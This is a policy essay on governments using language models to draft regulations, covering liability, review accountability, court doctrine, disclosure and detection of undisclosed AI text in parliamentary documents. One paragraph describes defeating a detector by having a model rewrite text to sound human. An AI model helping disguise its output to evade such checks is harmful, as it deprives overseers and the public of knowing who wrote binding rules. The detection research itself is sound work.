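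The choice between waiting for a rule to do harm and checking it beforehand resembles the choice between liability and regulation. The comparison is imperfect because Shavell wrote about private parties, and here the party at fault is a government.

Liability works well when the party creating a risk knows more about it than any outside authority, because the threat of paying damages gives that party a reason to use what it knows. A trucking company, for example, usually knows the condition of its brakes better than anyone else. But an agency that got its draft from a model in 20 minutes and barely checked it may know less about the rule's faults than the companies that have to follow it.

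The threat of having to pay for harm is also weaker for anyone who cannot pay in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows this with a model of accidents. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets could cause $10 million of harm, and a $50,000 precaution would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $100,000 of harm on average, but it would save the company only $10,000 on average, because the company can lose no more than its $1 million. The company therefore has no financial reason to buy it.

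The US government can afford to compensate people harmed by a bad regulation, but they can rarely make it pay. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence lawsuits against the government, excludes claims based on discretionary policy decisions. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fire aboard an airliner whose design federal regulators had certified using spot checks. The Court treated the choice of how much to check as a discretionary policy decision. An agency that decides to review AI drafts lightly would probably have similar protection.

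Victims can sometimes sue the company that followed the rule. That may compensate them, but it gives the agency little reason to write a better rule. Even if the government paid damages, the money would come from taxpayers, not from the official who set the deadline. Officials have other reasons to care, including elections, congressional hearings and their consciences. But elections and hearings can hold them to account only if someone traces the harm to the rule, and for a rare accident that could take longer than most officials stay in their jobs.

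Running costs favour waiting, because an agency must pay to check every draft but only has to repair the faulty rules. If 95 of 100 minor corrections are right, it may be cheaper to fix the other five later than to examine all 100 closely. This argument fails for a safety standard meant to prevent explosions, because the agency's repair bill leaves out most of the harm an explosion would cause.

### The harm that waiting does

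The critics' objections also apply to delay. Caputo describes a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air. Regulators took three years to change one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. If the stricter limit protects health, people who breathed dirtier air during those years were also hurt by a risk they did not choose, and nobody can undo their illnesses.

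A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to issue a rule now and repair it later. Suppose a sound rule prevents one accident a year, a faulty one causes one more a year, and another year of checking would certainly expose the fault. Let p be the chance that the draft is faulty and L the number of years from issue to repair. Issuing the rule now comes out ahead if

1 − p > p × L, or p < 1 / (1 + L)

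The left side of the first inequality is the expected number of accidents prevented by acting a year early, and the right side is the expected number caused by a fault. If the agency needs 14 years to detect the fault and one to replace the rule, the chance of a fault must be below 1 in 16, or about 6%. If it could detect the fault in seven weeks, almost any draft with a better-than-even chance of being sound would pass. (The calculation ignores the accidents that a corrected rule would have prevented before the repair, which would make both limits stricter.)

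Supporters of quick rules can therefore improve their case by producing better drafts or finding faults faster. The critics' case is strongest where neither is possible.

Supporters can also point out that analysis before a rule takes effect is often wrong. In 2000, the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated total costs more often than underestimated them, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply. An agency that keeps refining such a forecast may delay a good rule because of costs that never occur.

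This is a strong reason to look at results, but it does not justify a shorter check for drafting mistakes, which an agency can find without predicting how an industry will respond.

### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Correcting a rule after it takes effect works only if someone reviews it, and an agency busy with new rules has little reason to reopen old ones. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the government renews it. Most national regulations in Australia expire this way after about ten years. A scheduled review leaves the rule in force but requires officials to reconsider it. US agencies must review a rule within ten years if it significantly affects many small businesses.

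The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, recommends sunset clauses for rules about AI, partly out of concern that old laws will slow new technology. The recommendation does not address rules drafted by AI, but sunset clauses also suit a rule whose makers are unsure how well it will work, because they make it harder for an agency to promise repairs and then forget them.

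The date of a review matters because too few accidents may have happened by then to reveal a faulty rule. In the example with two accidents a year, a sound rule would lead to about ten accidents in five years and a faulty one to about 15. Under the 5% standard, reviewers would need to see at least 16 before blaming the rule, and a faulty rule has only a 43% chance of producing that many. Reviewers who relied on accident counts after five years would therefore clear a faulty rule more often than not, and officials could wrongly treat its renewal as evidence that it was safe.

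Sunset clauses also create work. If a model raised the output of the office in the earlier example to 40 rules a month, it would issue 480 a year. If each rule expired after five years and a proper review took 60 hours, renewals alone would eventually need 28,800 hours a year, four times the office's 7,200 review hours. Officials would be tempted to renew the rules in bulk. Idaho faced a version of this problem in 2019, when its legislature adjourned without renewing the state's administrative rules. The governor had less than three months to decide which to reissue, which gave the state an unusual chance to drop old rules but little time to study each one.

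Expiry can also be unsafe. If a safety rule expires because nobody had time to review it, the public loses the protection. A repeal leaves no rule to expire, so to make it temporary, the agency would have to write that the old rule returns on a certain date unless officials decide otherwise. DOGE's plan to repeal half of all federal regulations would have been far less risky with such a clause, though companies might have kept their old equipment until they knew which rules were coming back.

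AI could help with some of this work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has recommended using it to find outdated rules, typographical errors and broken cross-references. Skerry opposes both any use of AI in these reviews and a bill that would let agency heads order a review of any regulation, because Skerry expects officials to use the reviews to weaken protections. For a review to be fair, reviewers would also have to ask whether a rule is too lax and whether an earlier repeal has done harm.

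### Making agencies answer for results

James Broughel, an economist on the board of the Fulcrum Foundation, a state regulation think tank, wants agencies to be accountable for outcomes. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) responds to an essay in which Caputo argued that AI could make bureaucracies more capable and easier to understand. Broughel thinks Caputo explained what agencies could produce with AI but left out what officials want. If officials' incentives stay the same, agencies may use AI to give the public better-looking justifications without making better decisions.

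Broughel also expects AI to weaken public comment, one of the main checks before a rule takes effect. Of 52 federal offices that the Government Accountability Office surveyed, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take time and often a paid lawyer, so its quality was some evidence that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Even before modern chatbots, New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people who know the subject will have less reason to write them.

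If comments become less useful, agencies will have to learn more from results. This does not mean Broughel supports testing rules by the harm they do. An agency held accountable for accidents would have a good reason to check its drafts more carefully, just as liability gives a company a reason to maintain the brakes on its vehicles.

In reply, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Caputo thinks AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. For example, an advocacy group could have a model search a long rulemaking record for an accident study that the agency ignored in its preamble.

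Caputo's longer article also allows for testing by results. Caputo proposes that courts defer more to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems, and argues that people can compare those audits with what later happened. Caputo adds that the proposal would fail if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the audits would then become another layer of procedure.

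Better tools for finding faults achieve little if the officials who receive the findings want the rule anyway, as Broughel would expect. But agencies can answer for outcomes only if someone measures them, and an official cannot answer for an accident rate that takes 14 years to interpret. If an agency answered only for accidents that its rules caused, the safest course for its officials would be to issue no rules at all. So officials would also have to answer for accidents that a missing rule could have prevented, which are even harder to count.

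### Monitoring in addition to checking

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because each covers some of the other's failures. Regulation alone falls short because regulators lack knowledge, and liability alone does because some parties escape suit or cannot pay.

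Medicines in the United States already go through checks both before and after they go on sale. A company must first test a new drug, and the Food and Drug Administration then watches for side effects that the trials were too small or too short to reveal. According to Skerry, the FDA used AI in 2016 to look for undetected links between drugs and reported harms. Few people would want the agency to stop requiring trials because its monitoring had improved.

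People who disagree about regulation broadly agree on this question. Skerry wants government AI systems to be tested and assessed for risk before use and monitored continuously afterwards. Sill (2026), writing for the libertarian Reason Foundation in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for both human oversight and enforceable accountability.

An agency can start to use monitoring after a rule takes effect as a substitute for checking it beforehand. A manager who is short of lawyers might cut a review from 60 hours to 15 and cite next year's accident report as the safeguard. One test is whether the agency would have accepted the same review if it had no plan to monitor the rule. If it would have wanted a longer one, it is relying on harm to the public to reveal errors that reviewers might have caught.

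Monitoring is most useful for learning what a careful reviewer could not have known, such as how companies respond to a rule. Before the effective date, the agency should decide what to count, who will look at the figures and what result would trigger a change. If it expects 20 near misses a year under a rule, for example, it might promise a full review if there are 29 or more in the first year. A sound rule would trigger that review only about 3% of the time, while a rule that increased near misses by half would trigger it about 60% of the time. If the agency chose the number after seeing the first year's results, it could too easily find a reason to dismiss a bad year.

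## Who answers for rules produced at high volume

A promise to review a rule after 29 near misses achieves little if nobody at the agency has to explain why the rule failed. Officials can answer for a bad rule legally, politically or personally. Legal answerability means a court can strike the rule down. Political answerability means voters can remove the people behind it, or a superior can overrule or dismiss them. Personal answerability means others can fault a named person who reviewed the draft. After a pipeline explosion, residents might sue to overturn the inspection rule, a congressional committee might question the secretary, and the agency might reprimand the engineer who approved the inspection interval.

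All of this depends on somebody examining that particular rule, which becomes less likely as the number of rules grows.

### What volume does to courts, voters and reviewers

Courts review a rule only if somebody sues, and lawsuits are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that advocacy groups can afford 30 lawsuits a year against an agency that issues 100 rules, 20 of them unlawful. If the groups choose well, they can challenge all 20. If the agency issues 400 rules and the same share are unlawful, the groups can challenge at most 30 of the 80 unlawful ones. Companies will still sue over rules that cost them a lot of money, so the unlawful rules that survive will tend to be ones that hurt people without lawyers.

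Machine drafting also makes losing in court less of a setback for an agency. When a court rejects an agency's reasons for a rule, the agency can often issue the same rule again with better ones. Staff may need months to write new reasons by hand, which gives officials an incentive to get them right the first time. A model could draft them in an afternoon, which would weaken that incentive.

Courts seem to catch some hasty work. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant US rules proposed over four years, found that courts appeared more likely to overturn challenged rules that agencies had finished faster. This doesn't prove that haste caused the defeats, since agencies may hurry rules that are already legally weak.

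A Supreme Court case could make lawsuits against regulations less effective. The Trump administration has asked the Court to decide whether judges may cancel a regulation for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges could protect only the people who sued, an unlawful rule would still bind everyone else, and opponents would need many more lawsuits to get the same protection.

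Voters get one choice that covers thousands of decisions, and most of them will never hear about a change to a brake standard. They rely on journalists, legislators and advocacy groups to point out bad rules, and those people have limited time. Superiors have limited time too. An agency head with ten hours a month for new rules can spend an hour on each of ten rules, but only 15 minutes on each of 40. Limited time is an even bigger problem for statutes and ordinances, because courts generally don't require legislatures to give reasons, so voters have to do more of the checking.

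When a clause turns out to be a mistake, a reviewer who signs 10 drafts a month can probably explain why it seemed acceptable. One who signs 40 may not remember it, and can reasonably reply that nobody could have checked so many. If the agency accepts this excuse, no one answers for the mistake, but if it doesn't, it may punish someone who never had a fair chance to catch it.

### What US courts require of the official who decides

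Agencies have a duty of reasoned decision-making no matter who or what writes a rule's preamble. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under that decision, a rule is unlawful if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence. If a model leaves out an obvious alternative and nobody at the agency notices, a challenger can win without knowing that the agency used a model.

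The Court has also considered how much of the work an official must do personally. The *Morgan* cases began when the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In 1936, the Court held that they were entitled to prove this, because "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself.

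By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the secretary under oath about how he reached his decision. The Court disapproved, comparing him to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about the thinking behind a ruling. Later cases allow such questioning only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. So although an official has a duty to consider the evidence, a challenger can seldom find out whether the official did.

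The *Morgan* cases concerned a proceeding much like a trial, and courts ask less of officials in ordinary rulemaking. But even in rulemaking, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations, has warned that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach their duty to consider public comments. Ascher and Lewis think an agency could breach the same duty by accepting a model's summary without checking it, though they admit the limits of the court's warning are unclear. If 40 truckers explained that a new brake fails in extreme cold, and the model's summary mentioned only "concerns about cost", the official would reject an objection that nobody at the agency had read.

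To prove this, the truckers would have to overcome the presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth". Courts usually trust an agency's account of its process, record and reasons, though Kranz notes that judges have recently begun to question some federal explanations. The presumption saves courts from investigating every routine decision, but it is harder to justify when an agency issues so many rules that its officials could not have read them.

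### The standards that Ascher and Lewis propose

Ascher and Lewis draw on these doctrines to propose minimum standards for agencies that use language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked its model, deliberate about the policy itself, and publish its actual reasons. Its staff would also have to put independent effort into reading and considering comments. Ascher and Lewis quote the D.C. Circuit's position that responsibility for a policy decision stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

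Ascher and Lewis add, more tentatively, that an agency must not prejudge the result. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. They argue that AI might change this. Even a stubborn official can change course after reading a good comment, whereas a model with the wrong prompt may be unable to produce a reply that accepts any criticism. A court could answer that the official makes the decision, so only the official's mind matters. That answer is convincing if the official read the comments, but much less so if no one at the agency read anything except the model's rebuttals.

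The standards are clearest in extreme cases, such as DOGE's plan to give a person 12 minutes to review each deregulatory proposal. Ascher and Lewis call them a minimum and leave open how they would apply when staff do more. For example, the standards don't settle whether an agency has deliberated if a lawyer spends two days on a machine-written preamble and changes a tenth of it.

Who answers for a rule may depend partly on what the agency asked the model to do. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog suggests that an agency is on firmer legal ground if a model sets out three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and officials choose one. If officials simply adopt the only standard the model proposes, they may have breached their duty to consider alternatives. This distinction is useful because a court could see it in the documents. But the three options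 would still come from the model, and officials who read nothing else might not realise that a better one was missing.

### The lawsuits so far

No lawsuit appears to have asked a court to strike down a rule because an AI model helped write it. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions linked to AI, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. One difficulty is that agencies must explain their decisions, but people generally can't trace how a current AI system reached its conclusions. A court might not need to know how the system reached them if staff had checked the conclusions and could defend them independently.

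The closest ruling concerns the humanities grants that DOGE cancelled using ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon blocked about $100 million in cuts on 7 May 2026. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers only provided "context" for the decisions. The judge rejected this, pointing out that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. According to Ascher, she held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

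This should make it harder for an agency to blame a model for a bad rule. If officials adopt a preamble that contains a false accident rate, they are responsible for the error. But the ruling may not do much to reveal what happened inside an agency. The plaintiffs in the grants case brought constitutional claims and obtained both the ChatGPT exchanges and testimony from DOGE staff. In an ordinary challenge to a regulation, judges usually look only at the record the agency compiled, which may not include prompts.

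Advocacy groups are therefore suing for information. Student Defense, which brings cases on behalf of students, asked in July 2025 for records showing whether and how AI was used to analyse comments in the Education Department's rulemaking, and sued in October. Democracy Forward, which obtained the housing department's papers on DOGE's tool, has also sued for records on AI in deregulation. Such lawsuits can reveal how an agency works, but they are slow, and companies may have been complying with a rule for a year before a group learns that a model analysed the comments on it.

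### Can anyone tell which rules a model wrote?

Dooling argues in a September 2026 abstract, reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, that challengers face a more basic problem: to challenge a rule over improper use of AI, they must first know which rules AI helped to write. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text. An agency could therefore break the law by having a model write a rule's preamble without anyone knowing to sue.

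The public has never known exactly who writes a regulation. Agencies don't usually name the staff who worked on one, and an industry group may have supplied some of the wording. Dooling thinks this secrecy, which the presumption of regularity reinforces, was perhaps acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warned that using contractors to staff rulemakings could create conflicts of interest, worsen an agency's reasoning and make its rules legally vulnerable. Dooling believes AI destroys the assumption because the tools are widely available, agencies are enthusiastic about them and political hostility to procedure is strong. She doubts that current law can ensure that humans make policy decisions if nobody can identify machine-written preambles.

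Her argument applies to challenges about how an agency wrote a rule. People can still challenge the rule's content, as they could in *State Farm*. If a preamble misstates a study, they can prove it by reading the study. But if they knew that a model wrote the preamble, they would know to look for invented sources and missing alternatives, which is valuable when an agency issues 400 rules and they have the resources to examine only 30. Dooling believes that officials must write their own reasons, so on that view a machine-written preamble breaches the agency's duty even if it contains no errors.

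Researchers have tested whether software can find undisclosed AI text in documents from the UK and Swedish parliaments. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, started with 1,400 texts from each country written before ChatGPT existed. They had a model summarise each text and then write a new one from the summary, as a busy politician might do from a few notes. They used these pairs to train a program that adds up a score for each passage:

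s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value for a particular word or pair of words in the passage, wᵢ is its weight and α is a constant. The program labels the passage as machine-written if the score is zero or more. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is the number of times the word appears in the machine texts and c₀ is the number of times it appears in the human texts. A word that appears 30 times in machine texts and 10 times in human texts therefore starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. This method lets anyone accused of using AI see which words raised the score.

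In tests on single paragraphs, the program was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. Suvanto and colleagues ran it on real documents, mostly UK ministers' written statements and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. Scoring each document as a whole, it flagged about 0.1% of UK statements in 2021 and 2.1% in early 2026. In Sweden, the share rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26.

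The program found more when it looked for documents with at least one suspicious paragraph, which made up 15.5% of UK statements in early 2026 and 9.4% of Swedish motions in 2025–26. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the documents for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", checked the matches by hand, and found no document that disclosed that a model had helped write it.

The program also flagged 2.35% of UK statements from 2021. Since ChatGPT didn't exist yet, these were almost certainly false alarms. The true share of documents with machine-written paragraphs, p, is roughly

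p = (r − f) / (t − f)

where r is the share flagged, f is the false-alarm rate and t is the share of machine-written documents that the program catches. If it catches them all, p for the UK in 2026 is about 13%. If it catches only half, p is about 27%. Nobody knows t for real parliamentary documents, because nobody knows which ones a model wrote.

These results partly contradict Dooling. Software can show that AI drafting is spreading through an institution whose members never mention it, and some commercial detectors make very few mistakes in tests. But she is right about human readers. Suvanto and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did little better than chance at recognising machine text.

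Proving that a model wrote a particular regulation is harder. UK statements average about 12 paragraphs, so a 2.35% false-alarm rate per statement is roughly 0.2% per paragraph. A human-written preamble of 1,000 paragraphs would then produce about two false alarms on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. Suvanto and colleagues could bring false alarms close to zero with a stricter setting that left about a tenth of the UK documents unclassified. But no one has shown that their program works on regulations, which are full of standard phrases.

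An agency could also disguise the text. When Suvanto and colleagues asked Gemini to make one machine-written passage sound more human, the passage became much shorter and its score fell just below zero, so the program would have classified it as human. Swapping a few words for synonyms was not enough. A high score is probably most useful to a challenger as a reason to request an agency's records. It would rarely be enough by itself to overcome the presumption of regularity.

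### Voters in Porto Alegre and Fulton County

People in Porto Alegre learned that ChatGPT had written the city's 2023 water-meter ordinance only because council member Ramiro Rosário told them. He did so after the council had passed it unanimously. Schneier on Security approves of how Rosário used ChatGPT but argues that he should have disclosed it before the vote. His colleagues might have voted the same way, but because they didn't know, they could not choose to read the ordinance more carefully, and residents could not ask them to.

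Rosário still answered politically for the ordinance in one sense, because he had put his name on it and voters who disliked how he had made it could vote against him. An unelected official who writes hundreds of minor rules with a model, and never mentions it, faces no such risk.

Before four agenda items came to a vote in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, Commissioner Dana Barrett accused colleagues of using AI to write all or part of them. She announced this the night before the commission's meeting on 16 September 2026. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that Marvin Arrington Jr. had introduced three of the items: a food measure, a policy on public comments, and a plan to dissolve the county's ethics board and change its ethics procedures. Bob Ellis had introduced the fourth, which revised the ethics code.

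Barrett's evidence came from GPTZero, a commercial detector that itself uses AI. She said "Voters did not elect AI to represent them" and called it "especially egregious" to let AI dictate ethics rules. Arrington replied that Barrett had mistaken "a software-generated probability for proof" and was trying to distract people from the substance of the legislation. *Should officials use AI to write laws?* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that one commissioner now wants rules on the practice.

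Arrington was right that a detector's score is not proof, especially for a type of document on which nobody has published the detector's error rate, and Barrett was right that residents have an interest in knowing who wrote their commissioners' ethics rules. But the score could not show whether a commissioner had decided to abolish the ethics board and then asked a model for the wording, or had asked a model how to reform ethics and accepted its answer. That was among the things people most needed to know, and reading the prompts and earlier drafts could have settled it in a few minutes. The commissioners mostly discussed policy at the meeting, which was probably a better use of their time than arguing about the score.

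Krell's proposed constitutional amendment in California would face the same problem of proof, with the validity of a law at stake.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Agencies often answer worries about AI by naming a responsible person, such as the Transportation Department's "qualified and responsible employee". This helps only if that person has a real chance to find mistakes. Otherwise, they can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation that chose it.

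One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those errors. But years of automation had also given the pilots little chance to maintain the skills they needed.

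The housing department's guide to DOGE's tool, which made deleting a section quicker than keeping it, could have had a similar effect on reviewers. If a deletion later left tenants without heating, the file would show a reviewer's name beside "AGREE", but might not show who had set the deadline, chosen the tool or made deletion the default.

Reviewers have some responsibility. A lawyer who signs a filing that cites an invented case can't blame a heavy workload, because lawyers can refuse to sign, and looking up a case takes minutes. An agency lawyer could also refuse to approve an unread draft, but a new employee who refuses repeatedly may lose the job. A fair system would blame people in proportion to their control over the result, so the manager who gave one lawyer 40 drafts would bear more blame than the lawyer who missed an exception in the thirty-first.

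A simple way to check whether reviewers have real power is to find out how often they stop or substantially change a draft, and what happens to those reviewers afterwards. If no reviewer has ever stopped a draft, either the drafts are excellent or the reviewers are only expected to sign them.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of these questions open. It bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Rangone and Megale (2025) point out in *Risks Without Rights?* that the Act does not ban using AI to make laws and regulations. They don't think it should, because a general ban would block useful innovation, but they find that the Act overlooks serious risks by leaving lawmaking out of its high-risk category.

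They sort uses by how closely they affect the decision. "Core" uses form part of the decision itself, such as writing a law, summarising a consultation or choosing which old rules to repeal. "Ancillary" uses only assist, such as polishing a text people have already written. "Quasi-core" uses could either influence the decision or merely support it, depending on how officials use them. This classification is more useful than asking whether a ministry "uses AI", because it distinguishes checking spelling from choosing who loses a benefit.

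Some of the risks are specific to parliaments. In Italy, members often approve amendments in batches, without a compulsory assessment of their effects. A model could alter the meaning of a provision through one of these amendments, or help a party produce a flood of them. Rangone and Megale also worry about software that looks for rules to repeal. A program that counts obligations but not exemptions would overestimate a law's burden. If it wrongly marked protections for a disadvantaged group as redundant, repealing them could violate the right to equal treatment.

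The Act's disclosure duty, as adopted in 2024, requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is doubtful that the duty covers binding laws. It more likely covers a ministry's explanatory notes, but an official could avoid labelling those by reviewing them. Rangone and Megale see codes of conduct and national rules for public authorities as more realistic than a new EU act, partly because the Act's risk categories are hard to amend.

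### Disclosure, prompts, signatures and a cap

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and governments already recommend it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines recommend that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, and UK government guidance encourages similar labels. The results from the UK and Sweden suggest that recommendations are not enough. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* requires state agencies to label any content that AI generated or helped to write, and to have qualified staff review it. Because the standard is for state agencies, it presumably doesn't cover county commissioners.

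US law may already require some disclosure of AI use. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that an agency must reveal the critical facts, data and assumptions behind a proposed rule, and that these could include its use of AI. Ascher's organisation tested this approach by submitting a comment on a personnel rule, asking whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product, what prompts and outputs, and how staff had checked the results. Ascher accepts that the law may not require an answer to every question, but thinks the agency probably has to give a reasoned response to the arguments for disclosure.

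This is a clever use of the comment process because anyone can copy the questions into a comment on the next proposal. An agency that falsely denied using AI would also risk losing the court's trust. But the method doesn't work for rules that skip public comment, and those are the rules the fewest people read.

If a model helps with every rule, a bare "AI-assisted" label would soon become uninformative, because it would appear on both a corrected address and a new limit for toxic fumes. A useful label would specify what the model did, for example "a model drafted sections 4 to 9 and summarised the comments; staff wrote the reasons". An overworked advocacy group could then see where to start.

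Kept prompts are evidence that an agency can't easily rewrite later. In the grants case, the wording of the prompt helped prove discrimination, and Kingsland's chat logs became public through a records request. An agency that shows prompts to its reviewers, as *Some First Principles* recommends, has little reason to delete them a week later, and they take up almost no storage. The main drawbacks are reduced privacy and candour, since staff may stop asking a model naive but useful questions if a reporter could read them. An agency could reduce this problem by keeping the prompts for every final rule but releasing them only to courts and inspectors for the first few years. Prompts also can't show whether anyone checked the answers, and staff who want to hide something can use a personal account.

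A signed record of review fills part of that gap. It would list who read which sections, how long they spent, which sources they opened, what they changed and what they didn't have time to check. Listing what went unchecked is especially important because it lets a reviewer warn others without refusing to sign. The manager who set the deadline should sign the same record, so that the reviewer isn't blamed for problems they had little power to prevent. If a lawyer writes "I had two hours and did not check the comments" and the manager issues the rule anyway, anyone who reads the record can see that the manager took the risk.

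People can fill in such forms carelessly, or have a model fill them in. An inspector could check a random sample by asking reviewers to explain a few of the clauses they approved. If a record lists six hours of work but the reviewer can't say what the rule does, the agency has reason to doubt its other records.

Disclosures, prompts and signatures all add documents to read. At 400 rules a year, busy courts, journalists and legislators would have 400 more files to examine. A cap on the number of rules per responsible official limits the volume itself. If a proper review takes 60 hours and an official has 120 hours a month for reviews, the cap would be two rules a month. This would turn Ascher's principle of drafting no more than people can check into a number that outsiders could verify.

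An agency could evade a cap on rules by putting ten changes into one document, or by naming officials who do no reviewing. A cap on review hours would be harder to evade than a cap on documents. A small correction would use up half an hour of an official's time, and a pipeline standard might use up several months. The cap would need an exception for emergencies, such as a ban on a faulty aircraft part, with a full review soon afterwards.

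A cap would sometimes delay good rules, as supporters of fast drafting would object. But an agency that wants to issue more rules could raise its limit by hiring or training more reviewers, or by showing in a proper trial that a new tool lets them find the same errors in less time, though not just by buying a faster model.
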